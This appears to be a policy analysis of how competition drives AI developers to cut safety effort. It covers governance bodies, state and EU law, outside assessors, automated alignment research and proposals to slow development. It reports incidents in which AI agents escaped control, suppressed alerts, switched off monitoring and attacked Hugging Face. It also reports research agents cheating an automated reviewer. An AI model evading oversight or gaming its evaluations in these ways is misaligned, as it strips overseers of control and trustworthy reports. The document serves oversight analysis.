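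This result is partly circular. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, so the contest accounts for any speed that the other cause doesn't explain. If developers also hurry because they have to pay for chips they have ordered, or because their leaders don't believe the risks are high, the model counts that as competition for the prize.

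The method also fails under some plausible assumptions. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50% share. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, for example, can't use Gan's breakdown.

Gan tests what happens when every developer is forced to spend more on safety. Raising safety's share of spending from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54% if developers are free to keep racing. In this scenario, a fast increase in safety effort helps much less than slowing down together. One developer slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

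### An experiment on falling behind

None of these models tests how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the results of a game in which pairs of people played competing AI developers.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which AI models played the same game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned.

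The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. Players whose maximum risk was 90% were no more careful than those whose maximum was 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

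In one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, which left out each player's first choice, the increase was about 27% and was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.113).

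The pattern didn't hold after every kind of round. If a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimates suggest that being behind made another unsafe choice slightly less likely. The stronger finding was that players copied each other. An opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 84% (p = 0.002).

Players in the experiment started level, so those who fell behind had usually made more safe choices than their opponents. Some of them may have switched to unsafe development because their choices varied from round to round, rather than because they were behind. A future experiment could give randomly chosen players a head start and compare their choices with their opponents'.

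Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. The model roughly matched how often each group chose unsafe development, but it fitted best when players changed strategy almost at random, so it adds little support for any particular explanation.

The players also differed greatly from companies. They could become safe again in the next round without extra penalty, and a player's setback hurt nobody else. A company has to persuade staff, investors and perhaps regulators before it changes course. These groups could slow its reaction to a rival or push it to react faster.

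## What stops a developer from cutting safety effort?

Directors, regulators, employees, customers and outside assessors can all make it harder for an AI developer to cut safety effort. Most do this by delaying a release, demanding a document or punishing a false statement. Few can see how many people or chips a company assigns to safety work. There seems to be no public case of any of them reversing a cut.

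### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

The OpenAI Foundation's four-member Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a new AI system it considers unsafe, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked the plan, because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. They let it go ahead on conditions, including a promise from OpenAI that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. Kolter doesn't sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions.

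Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the power to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee could probably act within days, but it depends on the company for most of its information. None of the powers Kolter described covers hiring, budgets or compute. The committee can still affect them indirectly. If it delays a model's release until the model is properly tested, OpenAI has to find the staff and compute for testing or go without the revenue. This doesn't protect research that isn't tied to a product, such as the Superalignment team's.

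Constantin describes the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which came nine months after the agreements. There is no public sign that the committee or either attorney general tried to prevent it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already suggested that he wouldn't supervise OpenAI's resources. In September 2025, after several deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, he said of the company's safety measures, "We leave it to them for the how", and that his office was interested in the outcome (The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025)). He expected a response within days or weeks. A regulator has good reason to work this way, since its lawyers know less than OpenAI about how many testers a model needs. But harm may appear long after a developer cuts safety effort, and a regulator that watches only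 outcomes won't notice the cut until then.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said OpenAI's concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". That commitment is hard to enforce against gradual cuts. If OpenAI reduced a team from 50 people to 40 and said that 40 were enough, the state would have to show that OpenAI made the cut for financial reasons. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

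### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and it doesn't run daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

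To reverse a cut in safety staff, Anthropic's trust would first have to learn about it and persuade the directors to act. If they refused, the trust could replace them and hope that the new directors would overrule or replace the chief executive. This power is a strong threat in a serious dispute, but it is poorly suited to stopping a manager from moving ten researchers to another team. The trust's most direct safety powers concern the company's risk reports. It must approve some of them and can ask for outside reviews.

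The trustees may not be looking for such cuts either. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Its newest member is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

Seven of Anthropic's founders belong to Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven decides how Founder LLC votes, so any four of them control that 50.1% (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

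This arrangement protects safety effort from investors' votes. Public shareholders would have only 49.9% of the votes, so they could not halve the safety budget even if they all voted to. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit, and it told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Shareholders could still put pressure on the founders by selling, because a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or to pay staff in shares.

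It doesn't protect safety effort from the founders. If they came to believe that Anthropic had to move faster to stay ahead, only the trust could easily oppose them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which describes the committee, doesn't mention it having any power over budgets.

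Once most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile buyer would need two elections to replace a majority, and so would shareholders who thought the board was neglecting safety.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's board had as much legal authority as a board can have when it fired Altman in November 2023. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, so they could have let the company lose most of its value of more than $80 billion. Altman returned five days later, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff had pressed for his return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff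 signed a letter demanding it.

Later reports suggested that OpenAI's directors thought Altman had misled them. They weren't trying to protect a safety budget, but a board trying to undo a safety cut would face the same problem, because it needs staff and money to carry out its decisions. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors that the same thing couldn't happen there. He may be right about a sudden dismissal, since Anthropic's founders have votes that Altman lacked. But if the trust and the founders disagreed, employees could again decide the outcome.

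In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" weren't enough to change this (NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

### What the law requires

The table separates binding laws from voluntary undertakings.

| Rule | Main duty | Date | Maximum penalty | Binding? |
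|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
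| EU Code of Practice | Give those responsible for risk suitable staff, money and compute, among other measures | Published July 2025 | None of its own | Only on companies that sign |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | No |

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework from developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In it, they have to describe how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether safeguards are good enough, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, spending or compute.

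A developer may also change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company whose framework requires two months of expert testing breaks the law if it gives its testers only one, but probably doesn't if it first changes the requirement to one month and explains why. The law therefore makes it harder to cut testing secretly but lets the company decide how much testing to do.

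Companies can also write one document for the law and another for the public. Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If he is right, California may not be able to use SB 53 to enforce a promise made in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei has challenged parts of Calvin's wider list of criticisms.

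Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. Anthropic's safety compute cost an estimated $356 million in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million a day, so that fine would equal about half a day's spending. A company could commit many violations, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fines, but the penalty alone wouldn't make a large cut unprofitable.

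The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

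New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor who checks a company's conduct against the company's own framework can find that a required test didn't happen, but has no reason to object if the company halves a research team the framework never mentions.

The EU's Code of Practice deals most directly with resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing large-scale risks staff, money, compute and access to information appropriate to those risks, and to have management oversee these resources. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

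Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and following the code is a convenient way to show compliance. If the European Commission thought a developer had too few testers, it would probably have to argue that the shortage left the developer unable to assess or reduce its models' risks, which the Act requires. The maximum fine is much larger than California's and depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic could have faced a fine of up to about $138 million in 2026, and the limit will be at least $1 billion in 2027 because the company took in over $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

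The code's weakness is the word "appropriate". A developer that moves a fifth of its safety compute to a product can say the rest is still appropriate, and the Commission would need detailed internal figures to show otherwise.

American state AI laws might not last. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a proposal that would have overridden them (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Calvin also criticises Anthropic for sharing a draft federal bill that would replace significant parts of state law, although he grants that it has good provisions. Some legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A developer deciding whether to build a compliance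 team therefore can't be sure which rules it will have to follow in two years.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters calls the lawsuit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. California is relying on two older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances (conduct that endangers or obstructs the public) instead of SB 53.

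In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes three kinds of allegation that bear on safety effort:

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI promised constant oversight but ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
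- **Safeguards.** OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models while it trains and tests them, and it ran those tests in an environment it should have known was unsafe. It also broke its own internal policies.
- **Priorities.** The attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI did far less monitoring than it promised. Its opening paragraphs don't accuse OpenAI of dismissing safety staff or cutting their budget. The allegation about priorities fits the account of the two employees who warned executives that monitoring was inadequate, but it may rest on the same press reports, in which case the two aren't independent evidence.

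The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

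OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was investing significantly more to intervene faster when its models misbehave (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). No court has tested any of the state's claims (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

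California sued OpenAI 126 days after the attack ended, and a trial could take years. The state wants a judge to order safer testing, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices challenged in the suit. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

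A court order could protect safety resources better than a fine. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every test that uses tools, the company would have to keep devoting compute to that monitoring even if a rival pulled ahead.

### Employees and customers

Employees know more than any regulator about whether safety work is shrinking, and they can act within days. In November 2023, OpenAI staff forced Sam Altman's return by threatening to leave, but they also held valuable shares in the company. Employees can use such a threat to protect whatever most of them care about, which may be safety, their leaders or the value of their shares.

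In July 2026, employees of several developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers OpenAI later fired, said 1,386 people had signed. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), which would put their total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

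A petition to the government does an employer little harm unless the government acts, whereas a threat by employees to resign could do much more. A tenth of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would be about 530 people, more than three times the number of engineers it reassigned after the July incidents. The threat works best if nobody has to carry it out, because resignations by safety researchers reduce safety effort, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Resignations can still attract attention, and news of an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 reached lawmakers and others outside the field, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

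OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made it riskier for staff to pressure the company over safety. Korbak, one of the three, said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that safety concerns were the reason (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

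SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR about a cut in monitoring may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with it the following month.

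Customers can pressure a developer by buying from a rival, but they mostly judge the finished product. Business customers would soon have noticed the flaws that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Customers may punish too much caution as well as too little. They can't see an unmonitored training run, so their choices do little to protect the safety work that might have prevented the July attack.

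### Outside assessors and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The agreements the company signed on 16 November are narrower. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | First phase | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
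| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms make it harder for the company to hide a bad result.

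The four assessors are less likely to notice a cut in staff or compute. None is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and none can read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance.

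OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. A longer programme would help, because an assessor who visits for six weeks sees the level of safety effort during that period but can't tell whether it is falling. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which could allow a comparison with the first.

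According to ITPro, the assessments also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, which would matter more if the government were watching for breaches. Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

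Informal government pressure can still work quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. Such a request needs no new law or trial, but it leaves no lasting rule and applies to a release rather than the resources behind it.

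### When a rule protects the wrong work

A rule that fixed safety resources in detail would stop some cuts, but it could also keep people and chips on work that no longer helps. Korbak warned in October 2026 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If a law passed a year earlier had required developers to spend a fixed share of safety compute on reading models' written reasoning, they would have had to keep doing so even as that reasoning became less informative.

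Suppose a company has 100 units of safety compute, and a rule reserves 60 of them for reading models' reasoning. The other 40 go to stronger sandboxes. At first, each unit used for reading catches ten dangerous actions a year and each unit used for sandboxes prevents six, so together they stop 840 a year.

Models then learn to hide their reasoning, so each unit of reading catches only two, and the total falls to 360. A company that could move all 100 units to sandboxes would stop 600, which is 240 more than it stops under the rule.

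But a company without the rule might not keep all 100 units on safety. If competition led it to move 50 units to a product and put the other 50 into sandboxes, it would stop only 300 dangerous actions. In this example, even the outdated rule is better than no rule if the company would otherwise keep fewer than 60 units on safety.

A minimum for total safety compute would avoid the worst of both problems, because the company could change which safety work it did as long as the total stayed above the minimum. But it would also give the company a reason to count ordinary product work as safety work. A minimum number of safety staff could also become outdated as AI systems take over more of the testing. The company might have to keep people on tasks that no longer need them while it was short of chips.

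Procedures can also go out of date. Many safety rules apply to a model's release, which made sense when most of the danger came from customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A company that spent months on checks before each release could have missed that danger, and the checks would have occupied testers who might otherwise have been watching training runs.

The EU code's requirement for "appropriate" resources can adapt to such changes, but outsiders can't easily check it. A fixed percentage is easier to check but more likely to become outdated. A compromise would let developers move resources between kinds of safety work if they record the change and their reasons, and show an assessor the staff and compute figures from before and after. OpenAI's assessors could review those figures if their next agreements covered them.

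## What can safety commitments be traded for, and where does trading fail?

Trades involving safety commitments fail for different reasons, depending on what is exchanged. If a company is allowed to move resources between kinds of safety work, someone has to judge how much of one makes up for the loss of another. A safety team that loses ten researchers, for example, may or may not do as well with more chips. Developers also trade safety for speed and revenue, and they offer to hold back if their rivals do the same.

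### Can compute replace safety researchers?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the work of alignment researchers. The three researchers, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small, publicly available models. The failures included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak".

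Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. It then posted the result for the other four and tried again. On each of three to five public tests, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

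The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, also spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about \$960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips on which they trained the models. One researcher cost up to \$1,200,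 at \$150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had only one attempt and couldn't learn from the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would, on average, have been about five points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might have done better.

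The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea, which is the result most favourable to automation.

All of this depends on having a good test, which lets people examine only the few methods at the top of the ranking. Without one, they might have to examine all 1,601 of the study's methods, which would take one person more than three years at four hours each. People also have to discover a failure before anyone can build a test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then wrongly believe that it had made its next model safe.

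Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might try harder.

In a trial closer to real development, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated safety audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A company that lost its alignment staff could apparently recover much of their work within days, but only for failures it already knows how to measure.

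OpenAI's experience also suggests that agents can replace only some research work. Its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

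Suppose a team of ten can check 20 results a week and its agents produce 50. Doubling the agents' compute would raise their output to 100, but the team would still check only 20. If five people left, the team would check only 10. In a team like this, extra compute can replace people who produce results, but it makes the people who check them more valuable.

More agents also need more chips for their experiments. OpenAI has warned that the supply of compute, as well as the agents' ability, may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*). A safety team that uses agents because it can't hire could therefore run short of compute instead.

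### What OpenAI's researchers said they would give up

In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey that seems to quantify this exchange. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 40% of a team is worth 30% of its compute. Three researchers could produce those medians while disagreeing completely:

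| Researcher | Would give up this much compute | Or this much headcount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 20% |

Researcher A values compute far more than colleagues, and researcher C has the opposite view. Each was also valuing the agents, not estimating how many staff a given amount of compute is worth. OpenAI didn't limit the survey to safety researchers, whose answers might differ if their work needed more human judgement.

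Stated preferences are weak evidence, because a researcher who says they would give up 40% of the team doesn't have to choose which colleagues to lose or do their work afterwards. People may also overestimate how much the agents help. METR (2026) notes that how much faster people finish their tasks can differ from how much more value they create. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, even though nobody really needed it.

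The company's spending is better evidence. The median OpenAI researcher used \$2,400 worth of agents a day in October at the prices customers pay, or about \$600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is more than the \$555,000 salary OpenAI had advertised for its head of preparedness. The agents probably cost OpenAI less than customers pay, and researchers may use them heavily because they don't pay for them, but the company still chose to supply them. A better test would be to give some safety teams more compute and others more people for three months and compare their results.

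### Where safety has no steady price

A manager who trades safety for speed might assume that each week of delay buys about the same amount of safety. That works for some testing, but not for safeguards that protect little until they are almost complete. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose a company has 18,000 holes in its defences, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding each. If $n$ holes remain, the attacker's chance of getting in is

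$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

Fixing the first 90% of the holes would lower this chance from nearly 100% to 83%. Fixing the next 9% would lower it to 16%, with a tenth of the work if every hole takes equally long to fix. A company that stopped at 90% to save time would have done most of the work for very little protection. Real holes differ in how dangerous they are and how easy they are to find, so a company should fix the worst ones first, though a determined attacker would still need only one of the remaining holes.

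The timing of safety work matters too. A company that waits until a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are stolen before protecting them can't get them back, even if it spends as much as it would have before the theft. Anthropic gave this as one reason for postponing its next model's training. Similarly, a test that finds a dangerous ability after release may help the next model's users, but it can't undo harm already done.

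Some research can't be sped up by adding people or chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, lists the time experiments take to run among the possible limits on faster research. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of alignment ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If answering a question takes four ten-day experiments, each depending on the one before, a six-week delay is just long enough. A three-week delay leaves time for only two of them, which may not yield any answer.

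Other work makes models both safer and more capable. Training a model to report its work honestly, for example, is safety work that also improves the product. The setup Chen and colleagues built could probably do capability research if someone replaced its safety tests with tests of coding or maths. A company that spends more on such work may not have given up any speed.

It is hard to establish how much even a single delay harms a developer. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's share price rose by about 9% on the day he announced the postponement, according to CNBC figures (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Investors evidently weren't alarmed, although the shares were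 also joining a major index that day, which forces some funds to buy, and Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month.

Anthropic's staff transfers are easier to see as a sacrifice of speed. By the end of November, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). People from those teams would otherwise have been making its models more capable or cheaper to run. The product engineers it moved in August were less central to that work.

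### Amodei's proposal to slow down

A developer loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a way for developers to slow down together. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He asked developers to leave enough time for safeguards and outside checks, not to stop training.

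His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

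Anthropic was more guarded with investors in October. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company would take on evaluators by itself but would pace development further only if the whole industry did. He also says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow. The two positions are compatible if every developer slows down together, but Anthropic would have a strong reason to continue if the others didn't.

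In late November, Amodei went somewhat further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic is now trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help with research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If developers need $C$ days to build each new model with the help of the last, and do nothing useful during a wait of $w$ days, the wait slows progress by

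$$\frac{w}{C + w}.$$

| Days to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |

These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. The effect grows as development speeds up, which is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. While each model takes months to build, a 14-day wait is a small delay, so Anthropic can go first without losing much ground. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help rivals cooperate, and one is that a developer loses little if it cooperates and others don't. The others are trust, large shared gains, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

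### How other developers replied

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei in September and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

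Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't stop a company from using its best model internally to build the next one. Mark Zuckerberg rejected the idea of an agreement and told developers to police themselves without a cartel.

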